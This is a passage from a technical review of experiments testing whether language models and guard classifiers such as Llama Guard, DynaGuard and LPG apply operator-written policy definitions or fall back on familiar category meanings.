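Mishra and colleagues provide the clearest count of what models do when a name and a definition conflict. They gave Mistral-7B 1,000 documents from each of the three political datasets and repeated the test with ten rearrangements of the definitions. The only labelled examples in the prompts were any that the codebook itself contained.

| Dataset | Kept the original label | Followed the definition | Other label | Invalid |
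|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests (8 categories) | 55.8% | 10.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12) | 20.9% | 12.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos (49) | 30.3% | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

On all three datasets, the model kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition. On the protest data, it followed the new definition 10.8% of the time, no better than the 12.5% expected from picking at random among the eight names.

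The definitions still had some influence. Mistral-7B scores an F1 of about 0.44 on the Pakistan data when given only the names, so if it had ignored the definitions, it should have kept the original label in very roughly 44% of cases, but it did so in only 20.9%. When it gave a valid answer other than the original label, it chose the label matching the definition about twice as often as it would have by choosing evenly among the remaining names. Swapping the definitions often changed the model's usual answer without leading it to the label that matched the definition.

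Larger models might follow their prompts more closely, so Mishra and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test on four models, with 200 documents per dataset and one rearrangement. Each cell gives the share of original labels kept, then the share of definitions followed.

| Model | Protests | Violence in Pakistan | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% / 16.5% | 15.5% / 6.0% | 28.5% / 3.0% |
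| Gemma-7B | 29.0% / 17.5% | 8.5% / 4.0% | 18.0% / 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5% / 28.0% | 32.5% / 18.0% | 31.5% / 7.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.0% / 24.5% | 45.0% / 24.5% | 49.5% / 0.0% |

Llama-3.3-70B kept the original label more often than any of the smaller models on every dataset. It followed the definitions more often than Llama-3-8B only on the Pakistan data, and on the manifestos it followed them in none of the 200 documents. The larger model gave fewer answers that matched neither label, but mostly because it kept the original label more often.

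The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only one rearrangement. Across the ten rearrangements in the main test, Mistral-7B's rate of following definitions on the Pakistan data had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The two Llama models also differ in more than size. The results show that 70 billion parameters are not enough to solve the problem, but both models are from 2024, so the results don't show how the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

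### Mappings and boundaries

No operator would define harassment as advertising. A person given such a policy would probably ask whether someone had mixed up two lines, and a model that sticks to the usual meaning may be making a sensible guess about what the operator intended. He and colleagues did not test human coders on their altered codebooks, so the models' low scores have no human baseline.

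The test also requires something different from the model than a custom policy usually does. A swap keeps the content of the definitions, so the model doesn't need a new concept of advertising and only has to report it under a different name. Mishra and colleagues say that their test covers changes in the mapping between names and definitions, but not new category boundaries. The recipe site's alcohol rule changes a boundary, because it keeps the name "Alcohol" but extends the category to cooking wine.

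A model could fail the swap and still apply the alcohol rule, because nothing in that rule conflicts with its name. It could also pass the swap and still allow the chicken in wine, because using an unusual label for a familiar concept doesn't require applying an unfamiliar boundary. The elephant test is closer to a boundary change because it keeps the name and adds an exclusion, and small models failed that too. Whether the boundary itself is a good one is a separate question, and Halterman and Keith (2026) argue in *What is a protest anyway?* that defining the concept well remains a first-order concern.

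### Fine-tuning on one codebook

When prompting fails, the usual remedy is to train the model on labelled examples. Halterman and Keith did this with prompts that contained the full codebook, a document and the correct label. Training raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82, and Llama-8B's from 0.57 to 0.81. The gains on protests were smaller, at 0.07 for both models.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether such training also makes a model follow definitions more closely. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each of the three datasets using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They ran the swap test on the models before and after training, with the same 1,000 documents and ten rearrangements. The table gives the change in percentage points.

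| Model and dataset | Kept the original label | Followed the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, protests | +10.8 | −3.9 |
| Mistral-7B, violence in Pakistan | +29.4 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B, party manifestos | +7.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, protests | +9.9 | −3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, violence in Pakistan | +19.0 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, party manifestos | +4.6 | +2.0 |

Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, and in all sixty comparisons behind them. Adherence to the definitions fell for both models on protests. It rose clearly only for Llama on the manifestos, and by less than half as much as agreement with the original labels did. The other three changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Accuracy under the normal codebook improved in all six cases, so someone looking only at accuracy would have judged the training a complete success.

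The training labels explain much of this. They all followed the original mapping, so a model could reduce its errors by linking certain kinds of text more firmly to certain names, and checking the definitions gave it no advantage. Before training, many of Mistral-7B's answers on the Pakistan data matched neither label. After training, it classified those texts more reliably, but according to the original mapping. If it had learned to follow the codebook better, its answers should have matched the definitions more often.

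This complicates Meta's advice to fine-tune Llama Guard for a custom taxonomy. Fine-tuning will probably make the guard apply the operator's current rules more accurately. But if the operator later rewrites a definition and changes only the prompt, the tuned guard may be more likely than an untuned one to keep applying the old rule. The experiment does not cover training on many conflicting policies, where the correct label depends on the policy in the prompt.

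### What the examples contribute

Labelled examples in the prompt are the easier remedy, but a model may just copy the label of the examples most like the new text. A nearest-neighbour vote does only this, without using any definition. Suppose the recipe site receives a recipe for pork in cider. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and finds the five past texts closest to the recipe. If four of them are labelled "violation", the vote is "violation".

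Mishra and colleagues compared this vote with language models that had the same examples in their prompts. For each document, they retrieved the 8, 10 or 20 most similar training texts, depending on the dataset. These are Mistral-7B's F1 scores on the test sets, with the vote in the last row:

| Method | Protests | Violence in Pakistan | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.665 | 0.449 | 0.394 |
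| Codebook only | 0.658 | 0.548 | 0.404 |
| Codebook and random examples | 0.615 | 0.635 | 0.396 |
| Codebook and nearest examples | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.551 |
| Nearest examples only | 0.710 | 0.778 | 0.555 |
| Vote among the nearest examples | 0.649 | 0.760 | 0.515 |

On the manifestos, adding the nearest examples to the codebook raised the score from 0.404 to 0.551, a gain of 0.147. The vote alone scored 0.515, which is 0.111 above the codebook and recovers 75% of that gain. Across the development and test sets, the vote recovered 74% to 75% of the gain on the manifestos and 88% to 93% on the Pakistan data. Mishra and colleagues leave out the protest data because the gain there was too small to divide sensibly.

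Most of the benefit was therefore available without giving a language model any definitions. The fifth row also supports this, because removing the codebook did not lower Mistral-7B's scores once it had the nearest examples. Random examples made no difference on the manifestos and lowered scores on the protests. They helped on the Pakistan data, but much less than the nearest examples did.

The language model, Mistral-7B, was more accurate than the vote in the harder cases. When the two leading labels among the examples retrieved for a manifesto sentence had almost equal support, Mistral-7B was right 47.6% of the time and the vote 28.9%. When all the examples had the same label, the vote did better, at 93.8% against 83.1%. A guard model might likewise add little where past decisions agree and more where they conflict.

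Llama Guard's few-shot gain on OpenAI's data may have a similar cause, although Inan and colleagues did not retrieve the nearest examples for each text. The voting explanation also fits the over-flagging in the Bluesky experiment, where the prompts contained only similar past violations, so every vote would have been for a violation.

### Relabelled examples

If models copy labels from similar examples, changing those labels should change the verdicts. Mishra and colleagues swapped the labels of two common categories in each dataset, such as "protest" and "rally", and kept the example texts and their order the same. They then counted how many documents the model moved from one of the two categories to the other.

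With only the relabelled examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B switched labels on 64% of these documents in the protest data, and Llama-3.3-70B on 69%. Adding the codebook with its original definitions cut these rates to 44% and 20%. Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 71% to 9% on the manifestos, but only from 89% to 79% on the Pakistan data. A codebook can thus reduce the effect of misleading examples, sometimes greatly. The definitions may not explain the whole reduction, since the codebook also put the list of familiar names back in the prompt.

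The team also tested what happens when an operator changes the definitions but forgets to update the examples. They swapped the definitions of the same two categories and scored the answers by the new definitions.

| Model and dataset | New definitions, no examples | New definitions, examples with old labels | New definitions, examples with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, protests | 0.349 | 0.221 | 0.567 |
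| Mistral-7B, violence in Pakistan | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.739 |
| Mistral-7B, party manifestos | 0.325 | 0.415 | 0.529 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, protests | 0.470 | 0.279 | 0.597 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, violence in Pakistan | 0.562 | 0.392 | 0.793 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, party manifestos | 0.420 | 0.433 | 0.563 |

In every row, the score was highest when the examples agreed with the new definitions. Examples with old labels lowered the score in three of the six rows. They raised it in the other three, partly because the swap leaves most categories unchanged and the examples still help with those. The two swapped categories make up only about 18% of the manifesto documents, compared with 87% of the protest documents.

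Mishra and colleagues removed this complication by moving every definition at once. Mistral-7B scored between 0.021 and 0.025 on the three test sets when the examples had the old labels, and between 0.485 and 0.704 when the labels matched the new definitions.

The experiment shows that a model can adopt an unfamiliar mapping when its examples support it, but rarely does so from definitions alone. The recovery doesn't prove that the examples taught the model to read the definitions, because a vote among the relabelled examples would also produce the new labels.

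Familiar category names can also make it harder for models to follow a new mapping. Mishra and colleagues replaced the names with neutral identifiers in the test where two categories were swapped but the examples kept their old labels. On the protest data, Mistral-7B's score under the new mapping rose from 0.221 to 0.480, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.279 to 0.454. On the Pakistan data, each model's score rose by only about 0.03, so the old examples were probably the larger problem there.

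An operator who uses past decisions as examples has to update them when the policy changes. Suppose the recipe site once allowed wine in cooking, and its prompt still includes an approved recipe for beef in red wine. If the new alcohol definition forbids cooking with wine, the approved recipe now illustrates the old rule, and it is also one of the texts most similar to the recipe for chicken in wine.

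## Familiar and unfamiliar categories: Poly-Guard and a study of model priors

An operator's definition may differ only slightly from a category's usual meaning, or it may describe a category that guards seldom cover. A model that relies on its prior should do best where the prior matches the definition. Casanova and colleagues tested this on general language models, using several meanings of toxicity. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 guards on rules from real platforms and professions, and found large differences between categories. Guards may understand some categories better than others, but there could be several other causes.

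### Comparing the model's definition with the dataset's

Casanova and colleagues measure what a model already associates with a concept, such as toxicity, by prompting it to describe in its own words what content qualifies. An encoder then turns the model's description and the dataset's official definition into lists of numbers. The team scores how similar the two lists are, averages the score over six encoders, and calls the result "definition-specific familiarity". A model that described alcohol in terms of under-age drinking and drink-driving would presumably score low against the recipe site's definition.

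They tested nine models, from Mistral-7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, on six datasets of toxic or hateful text, with 1,000 texts from each. The datasets disagree about what counts. One set of Twitter posts counts an insult as hate speech only if it targets a group by race, religion or a similar attribute. A set of gaming chat also counts ordinary insults and anything that spoils other players' enjoyment. These are the averages for six of the models on the five main datasets, with no definition in the prompt:

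| Dataset | Familiarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Twitter | 0.804 | 90.1% |
| Toxic gaming chat | 0.784 | 90.2% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.710 | 75.1% |
| Hateful comments on Fox News | 0.652 | 72.3% |
| Toxic forum comments (Jigsaw) | 0.458 | 70.5% |

The pattern is suggestive, but the datasets differ in more than familiarity. Some texts are harder to judge than others, and the Jigsaw definition is a single sentence, which may by itself make it look unlike a model's longer answer. Casanova and colleagues therefore removed the average differences between datasets and compared models on the same dataset. Models whose descriptions were closer to the dataset's definition tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 over 54 pairs of model and dataset (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). Familiarity thus accounts for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy.

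Memorized test data doesn't explain this. The team gave models the first 40% of a text and asked them to continue it. The models that reproduced more of the original were no more accurate.

The correlation stayed positive when the prompt included the official definition. It was 0.62 with four labelled examples and 0.53 with both the examples and the definition. If a supplied definition fully replaced the model's own, the model's own should no longer matter. However, a more capable model may be better at both describing toxicity and judging texts, and the main analysis adjusts for differences between datasets but not between models. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

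### How far definitions and examples change the verdicts

Across all nine models and the five main datasets, accuracy was 80.3% with only the task name in the prompt and 82.0% with the official definition. Four random examples gave 81.5%, and the definition and examples together gave 81.6%.

Adding the definition changed 11.3% of the verdicts, but nearly half of the changes were for the worse, so the net gain was only 1.7 points. With two possible verdicts, every change either corrects an error or creates one. In every 1,000 texts, the definition therefore corrected roughly 65 verdicts and made 48 wrong.

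Those 65 corrections are about a third of the 197 errors that the models made without a definition. Casanova and colleagues report that fuller prompts correct a similar share of initial errors, 34.8%. Their figure also includes prompts with deliberately mismatched definitions, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of the right definition.

Confident errors were the hardest to correct. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and fuller prompts corrected 51.8% of errors rated between 60 and 70 but only 20.8% of those rated above 90. In a separate test on six of the models, the team tried to correct errors in three rounds, first adding examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. This fixed 18.7% of all errors and 8.5% of the confident ones. Each model could see its earlier answers throughout, which may have encouraged it to repeat them.

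Examples helped much more outside toxicity. On two other tasks, detecting irony and telling opinion from fact, the models averaged 65.1% accuracy with the task name alone, 68.5% with a definition and 78.8% with examples. The definition lowered accuracy for three of the nine models. Examples may help more where a model's prior is unreliable, although irony may also be easier to demonstrate than to define.

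### A stricter or looser definition

The team also gave the models definitions from the wrong dataset. With narrow definitions, which cover only attacks on people's identity, the models flagged too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broad ones, which cover anything rude or discouraging, they flagged too many, by 9 to 13 points.

The models evidently responded to whether a definition was strict or lenient. This is more encouraging than the label-swap results for operators who only move a category's boundary, as the recipe site does. But as in the Bluesky experiment, the models may have flagged more or less content overall without applying the specific clauses.

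Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition the prompt contained, so an operator who pastes in the wrong policy can't expect a drop in the guard's confidence to reveal the mistake. Confidence shouldn't necessarily drop in that case, because the model has no information about which policy the operator meant to use.

Casanova and colleagues also report that one mismatched definition, from the Fox News dataset, averaged 82.6%, compared with 82.0% for the matching definitions. The comparison favors the Fox News definition because its average necessarily excludes the Fox News comments, which are among the hardest texts, while the average for the matching definitions includes them.

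The study has two gaps that matter for custom policies. None of the nine models is a dedicated guard, and toxicity is a familiar concept to all of them.

### Rules from platforms and professions

Kang and colleagues cover a much wider range of categories. They collected more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, computer code, cybersecurity and general regulation. The sources include the rules of Instagram and Reddit, codes of conduct from Google and Apple, guidance from American bar associations, and the European Union's AI Act.

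In the basic procedure, a program located the policies on the web, and GPT-4o extracted a list of prohibited actions from each. A second prompt split compound rules, merged duplicates and sorted the resulting rules into categories. Instagram's 26 policy documents yielded 137 rules in 23 categories. The whole dataset has over 1,000 rules in more than 400 categories.

The team then had language models with weak safety training write texts that broke each rule, some blatantly and some subtly. Another prompt asked for a safe version of each text, with as few edits as possible and the sensitive subject left in. For a rule against impersonation, an invented pair might be:

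```
Unsafe: I work for Instagram support. Send me your
        password and I'll unlock your account.
Safe:   Someone claiming to work for Instagram support
        asked for my password. Don't fall for it.
```

The pairs make it hard for a guard model to score well by reacting only to the subject. The dataset has over 100,000 items, including single statements, questions and whole conversations.

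The 19 guards include five versions of Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, WildGuard from the research institute AllenAI, and moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Another, LLM Guard, runs on GPT-4o. Kang and colleagues used each guard's default configuration and describe no step that puts the platforms' rules into the prompt. The benchmark thus mainly tests how well a guard's built-in rules match those of Instagram or a bar association. It provides little evidence of whether the guard would follow those rules if it had them.

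### Scores by domain

The table gives F1 for six of the guards. "Messaging" covers Instagram and X. On an evenly balanced set like this one, a guard that flagged everything would score 0.667.

| Guard | Messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.331 | 0.130 | 0.237 | 0.118 | 0.283 | 0.619 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.585 | 0.566 | 0.390 | 0.835 |
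| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.387 | 0.117 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.253 | 0.513 |
| WildGuard | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.865 | 0.764 | 0.550 | 0.802 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.711 | 0.679 | 0.904 | 0.802 | 0.638 | 0.850 |
| LLM Guard | 0.768 | 0.508 | 0.859 | 0.710 | 0.490 | 0.839 |

Only six of the 19 guards scored above 0.667 on messaging, and only Granite Guardian 3B did so on the AI Act. Llama Guard 4's scores range from 0.835 on cybersecurity to 0.053 on the AI Act, which prohibits, among other things, sorting people by biometric data. A guard whose own policy has no rule against such sorting applies that policy correctly when it labels a request for it safe.

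### Hate speech and false identities on Instagram

Scores can differ just as widely within a single platform. For Instagram, Kang and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Averaging the individual scores in their appendix over all 19 guards gives somewhat lower figures, 0.64 and 0.24, but a similar gap.

Recall and the false positive rate (the share of safe texts that a guard flags) are more informative than F1. Each cell below lists recall, then the false positive rate.

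| Guard | Hate speech | Identity misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 65% / 4% | 2% / 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45% / 47% | 49% / 41% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% / 16% | 33% / 16% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 87% / 16% | 0% / 0% |
| WildGuard | 97% / 31% | 52% / 37% |
| LLM Guard | 93% / 15% | 35% / 13% |
| Average of all 19 | 60% / 14% | 19% / 10% |

Llama Guard 3 1B has the third-highest F1 of all the guards on identity misrepresentation, at 0.515, but it flagged safe texts almost as often as unsafe ones. Over all 23 Instagram categories, both rates are about 44%. Random flagging could have done as well, so a respectable F1 in an unusual category doesn't prove that a guard can tell safe texts from unsafe ones in that category.

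The gap between the two rates is a better measure. For hate speech, the best guard flagged unsafe texts at a rate 79 percentage points higher than safe ones. For identity misrepresentation, no guard's gap exceeded 23 points.

### What else could explain a low score

A guard could have an accurate concept of impersonation and still score badly on identity misrepresentation, so better scores on hate speech don't show that the guards lack a concept of identity misrepresentation.

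A guard may miss a category of harmful text because its developer left that category out of the guard's rules and training data. Six guards flagged fewer than 1% of the texts that misrepresent someone's identity, and ShieldGemma 9B flagged none, though it caught 87% of the hate speech. Changes between versions of Llama Guard are consistent with this explanation. The second version added privacy and intellectual property to the taxonomy, and F1 on the matching Instagram categories rose from 0.084 to 0.546 and from 0.024 to 0.595, respectively. F1 on hate speech, which was already in the taxonomy, fell from 0.769 to 0.620. The taxonomy can't be the only cause, because F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.427 without a dedicated category, and the second version also had a newer base model.

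A general tendency to under-flag would lower recall in every category. Kang and colleagues find this tendency on social media, where precision averages 0.701 and recall only 0.479, but it doesn't explain the difference between these two categories well. If the guards could tell safe from unsafe content equally well in both and only used a higher threshold for identity misrepresentation, a fall in recall from 60% to 19% should have nearly eliminated false alarms, but the false alarm rate fell only from 14% to 10%.

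Some texts don't contain enough information for anyone to judge. For example, "I'm a nurse at this hospital" breaks a rule on false identities only if the claim is false, whereas hate speech usually shows in the wording. More context seems to help in other domains. Of the 14 guards that scored above a minimum, 12 did better on conversations than on single requests in the code domain, and 13 did in cybersecurity. Casanova and colleagues found a similar lack of context in gaming chat, where many of the models' least confident errors were on fragments such as "noob" or "bot".

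The rule itself may be vague. Instagram's category covers "authenticity" as well as misrepresentation, and people could disagree about whether a parody account or a pen name is authentic. A guard that classifies such cases defensibly would still lose points if the benchmark labels them differently.

Poly-Guard's labels can also be wrong, because each text takes its label from the prompt that produced it. A text meant as a "subtle" violation is labeled unsafe even if it breaks no rule, and a text minimally edited to make it safe might still contain the violation. Such errors would lower even a perfect guard's score, and they are probably more common where the rule is hard to define.

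However, labelling problems may not explain the models' errors. Jigsaw's labels are known to mark African American English as toxic too often, so Casanova and colleagues repeated their correction test on a related dataset designed to reduce that bias. Fuller prompts still corrected only 25% to 38% of each model's errors.

LLM Guard's results are another reason to doubt that the low scores come from models lacking the concepts. LLM Guard runs on GPT-4o, which can surely explain what impersonation is, yet its F1 is 0.894 on hate speech and 0.473 on identity misrepresentation.

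### Comparisons that would tell the causes apart

Each explanation predicts a different result if an experimenter changes one thing and keeps the texts the same.

| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The guard's prompt lacks the rule | Adding the definition closes most of the gap |
| Guard training neglected the category | The base model beats the guard when both have the same definition |
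| The base model lacks the concept | Base model and guard both fail with the name alone, and a definition or examples help both |
| The rule is vague | People who read the rule disagree with one another, and a clearer rule raises the score |
| The labels are wrong | People agree with one another but not with the labels |
| The texts lack context | People can't decide either, until they see the profile or conversation |
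| The guard leans towards "safe" | A lower threshold raises recall with few extra false alarms |

The simplest test is to run a guard on one category with and without its definition. For Llama Guard 4, that would mean adding Instagram's rules on false identities to the prompt and repeating the benchmark. The experimenter would have to measure false alarms as well as recall, because a longer prompt could make the guard flag more content of every kind.

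Mishra and colleagues made this kind of comparison with political texts. Adding the codebook to a list of category names raised Llama-3.3-70B's F1 from 0.591 to 0.704 on violence in Pakistan and from 0.443 to 0.485 on party manifestos. On protests, F1 fell slightly, from 0.664 to 0.652. The protest categories have informative names such as "rally" and "march", whereas the Pakistan categories depend partly on who attacked whom, which a name like "terrorism" doesn't specify. The F1 scores are averages over whole datasets, so they don't show which individual categories gained.

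Comparing a guard with its base model would show what safety training added or removed. Both models must be given the same definition, and both must be able to answer in the required format, which Llama 2 could not do on ToxicChat. Even if these conditions were met, the comparison would not show where the base model's own prior came from. All nine models in the study by Casanova and colleagues had already been through instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, so the team could not tell whether the models' fixed priors about toxicity came from that stage or from the web text used in earlier training.

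## DynaGuard: removing the violated rule

Training the same base model on different data and comparing the results is one way to see what safety training adds. A team from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One did this in 2025 while developing DynaGuard, a policy-conditioned guard. DynaGuard has no categories of its own. Its prompt contains a conversation and a list of rules, and it checks whether the assistant broke any of them. It comes in three sizes, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

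The rules can cover matters other than harm, such as refunds, which have no category in standard safety taxonomies. *DynaGuard* gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered customers by mistake.

### Training on business rules

The team wrote about 500 rules by hand, used three language models to expand them to 5,000, and then reviewed the rules to remove ambiguous ones. One rule forbids discounts, another allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days, and a third sends customers with a budget over $90,000 to the sales department. The team combined the rules into 40,000 policies. Most have only a few rules, but some have dozens.

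For each policy, a language model then wrote a conversation in which the assistant either follows the rules or breaks one, sometimes because the user tricks it. GPT-4o labelled the conversations by checking them against one rule at a time, which language models do more reliably than checking a whole list at once, as DynaGuard must. Human annotators reviewed 743 of the harder examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

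The final training mix had 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from four ordinary safety datasets. The safety datasets had no policies, so the team wrote simple ones, such as a ban on printing harmful content. After this supervised training, the model went through a round of reinforcement learning, in which it gave several answers to the same case and training strengthened those that scored above the average.

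DynaGuard can reason before giving its verdict or give the verdict straight away, because a third of its supervised examples included written reasoning before the verdict. The operator chooses between the two by starting the guard's answer with one of two markers. Reasoning adds little on the team's own benchmark, where the 8B model scored an F1 of 0.731 with it and 0.725 without.

### The DynaBench test set

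That benchmark is DynaBench. Its test set has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data. The median policy has ten rules and the longest has 91. The table compares F1 on DynaBench with F1 on WildGuard's test set, which covers ordinary safety. (WildGuard is also the name of a guard.)

| Model | WildGuard test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.699 | 0.131 |
| WildGuard | 0.742 | 0.209 |
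| Qwen3-8B, without guard training | 0.630 | 0.607 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.701 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 0.808 | 0.731 |

The two older guards beat Qwen3-8B on ordinary safety but did far worse on DynaBench, even though Llama Guard 3 had the policy in its prompt as an extra category. DynaGuard-8B did well on both. Its error rates were highest on rules that require factual knowledge (73.4%), rules with several clauses (60.7%) and rules that involve counting (53.4%).

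A high DynaBench score doesn't prove that a guard reads the rules. For *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an audit from Lexsi Labs, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trained a simple word-counting program on part of the test set and tested it on the rest. The program was given the conversations without the policies, yet it reached an F1 of 0.88, higher than any guard in the table. The wording of the test conversations evidently reveals many of the correct answers.

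But DynaGuard couldn't have learned this shortcut from its own training data. When the auditors trained the program on DynaBench's training set instead, its F1 on the test set fell to between 0.51 and 0.61. A guard that flagged everything would score 0.66, because 49.2% of the test conversations are violations.

### Safety training and rule training

To find out which data mattered, the DynaGuard team trained Qwen3-4B on different mixes and measured F1 on the same two test sets.

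| Training data | WildGuard test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.410 | 0.267 |
| Ordinary safety data | 0.796 | 0.333 |
| Business rules | 0.680 | 0.754 |
| Half of each, 40,000 examples | 0.772 | 0.667 |
| Half of each, 80,000 examples | 0.745 | 0.718 |

Safety training nearly doubled the WildGuard score but hardly changed the DynaBench score. The safety-trained model's F1 of 0.333 on DynaBench means that it caught only about 20% to 25% of the violations, assuming its flags were at least as accurate as random ones. It had learned to recognize harmful text, but an assistant can break a rule without producing harmful text, for example by offering a forbidden discount.

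Recognizing harm and applying an operator's rules therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. The separation is asymmetric, because training on business rules alone also raised the WildGuard score, from 0.410 to 0.680. Some of that gain came from learning to reason. When trained on business rules without reasoning examples or reinforcement learning, the model scored only 0.532 on WildGuard, although it did just as well on DynaBench, at 0.759.

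Mixed training produced good scores on both tests, though not the best on either. With 80,000 examples, the mixed model had as many business-rule examples in supervised training as the model trained only on business rules, but it scored 0.036 lower on DynaBench, a small loss for a guard that must also catch ordinary harm.

But the two kinds of data also differ in format. DynaBench conversations can have many turns and long policies, while the safety data mostly pairs short exchanges with simple bans. The unfamiliar format may explain part of the safety-trained model's failure. Its training also did little to teach it to use the policy, since nearly every policy amounted to a ban on harm.

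Better evidence that DynaGuard can use unfamiliar rules comes from a test with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions about the form of an answer. The team gave DynaGuard these instructions as its policy and had it check answers from another model, Ministral-8B. Whenever DynaGuard found a violation, Ministral-8B received the explanation and tried again. This raised the share of correct answers from 57.3% to 63.8%. Using three other guards in the same role left the share unchanged or lowered it slightly.

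### Deleting the broken rule

Llama Guard's training included texts whose violated category was missing from the prompt, and removing the violated rule can also test a guard. Suppose the recipe site's guard flags the chicken in wine, and an experimenter then deletes the alcohol rule but keeps the rules on advertising and nuts. If the guard still outputs "violation", its verdict didn't depend on the alcohol rule.

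In *LPG* (2026), Li, Zhao and Xiao ran this rule-removal test in May on texts that broke at least one rule in a list. They deleted only the broken rules and measured how often the verdict changed to "safe".

| Model | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

DynaGuard, the only one of the three models trained on custom policies, did worst. In nearly two thirds of cases, it still flagged the text after the violated rule was removed.

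Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on prior ideas about the content. That can't be the whole explanation, because when the team deleted every rule, all three models called nearly everything safe, and their F1 against the original labels fell below 0.06. DynaGuard evidently needs some policy in its prompt before it flags a text, but the policy often doesn't have to contain the relevant rule. The model may apply a related rule too broadly, or the presence of a list may itself make it more likely to flag a violation.

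DynaGuard's training could have taught the model to apply the supplied policy, or just to spot an assistant misbehaving, whatever the exact rule. Each business conversation was written for a particular policy, and the paper describes no step like the one in Llama Guard's training that deletes the violated rule and changes the label to "safe". Training would therefore rarely have penalized a model that flagged misbehavior without checking the rules.

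### Which verdicts the rate counts

The rate is informative only if it excludes texts that the model classified as safe before the violated rule was removed. Otherwise, a guard that never flags anything would score 100%.

Li and colleagues describe the rate as the fraction of violating texts whose verdict "flips" to safe, which suggests that they counted only texts the model had first flagged, but they don't say so outright. Qwen3-4B's other scores help to settle the matter. On the original DynaBench, its accuracy was 56.9% and its F1 was 0.230. With 267 violations among the 543 conversations, these figures imply that it flagged only about 35 violations. Each way of counting then allows a different range of results:

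| What the rate might count | Possible result for Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| All safe verdicts after the deletion, out of all violations | about 87% or more |
| Changed verdicts, out of all violations | about 13% or less |
| Changed verdicts, out of violations first flagged | 0% to 100% |

Only the last is compatible with 64%. The removal test apparently used a modified version of DynaBench, but Qwen3-4B's F1 on that version was similarly low, at 0.269, so the same reasoning applies. The rates almost certainly count only texts that the model first judged unsafe, and Qwen3-4B's 64% isn't the result of rarely flagging anything.

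Qwen3-4B's low flagging rate still matters for the comparison. If the 64% is based on about 35 texts, its margin of error is roughly 16 percentage points. The models' rates are also based on different texts. By the same arithmetic, DynaGuard-4B caught about 178 of the 267 violations on the original DynaBench and wrongly flagged about 64 conversations, while Qwen3-4B wrongly flagged about two. Qwen3-4B may flag a text only when it obviously matches a rule, and those verdicts are the most likely to change when the rule is removed. A fairer test would compare the models on texts that both flagged.

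Li and colleagues also claim that DynaGuard's training weakened an ability that general models retain. However, they compared DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-4B, and its base model is Qwen3-8B. In the DynaGuard team's tests on DynaBench, Qwen3-4B scored 0.267 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.607, so the smaller model is a poor substitute for the larger. DynaGuard's 36% is a bad result, but without a figure for Qwen3-8B on the same test, it doesn't show that training made the model worse.

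The test also assumes that the experimenter has found every broken rule. If they overlook a second violation in a policy with dozens of rules, "unsafe" would still be the right answer after the deletion.

### Shuffling the rules

The order of the rules shouldn't affect the verdict either. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,000 texts from GuardSet-X, where exactly one rule decides each text's label. They put that rule in a list with others and rearranged the list. The last column shows how often a model's verdict stayed the same.

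| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, rearranged | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost 7.4 points, the largest drop. It still changed its verdict less often than Qwen3-4B without reasoning, and remained slightly more accurate than that model after the rearrangement. But its changes were usually for the worse. The original order apparently helped DynaGuard, perhaps because the relevant rule tended to appear where the model could use it more easily.

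GuardReasoner, a guard trained to reason about ordinary safety, changed its verdicts most often and became more accurate. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this instability, as was also the case with the reordered codebooks that He and colleagues tested.

### LPG's remedy

Li and colleagues built their own guard, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), to fix both problems without the delay of written reasoning. LPG is based on Qwen3-4B and must list the rules it predicts the text breaks, for example "unsafe, policy 3".

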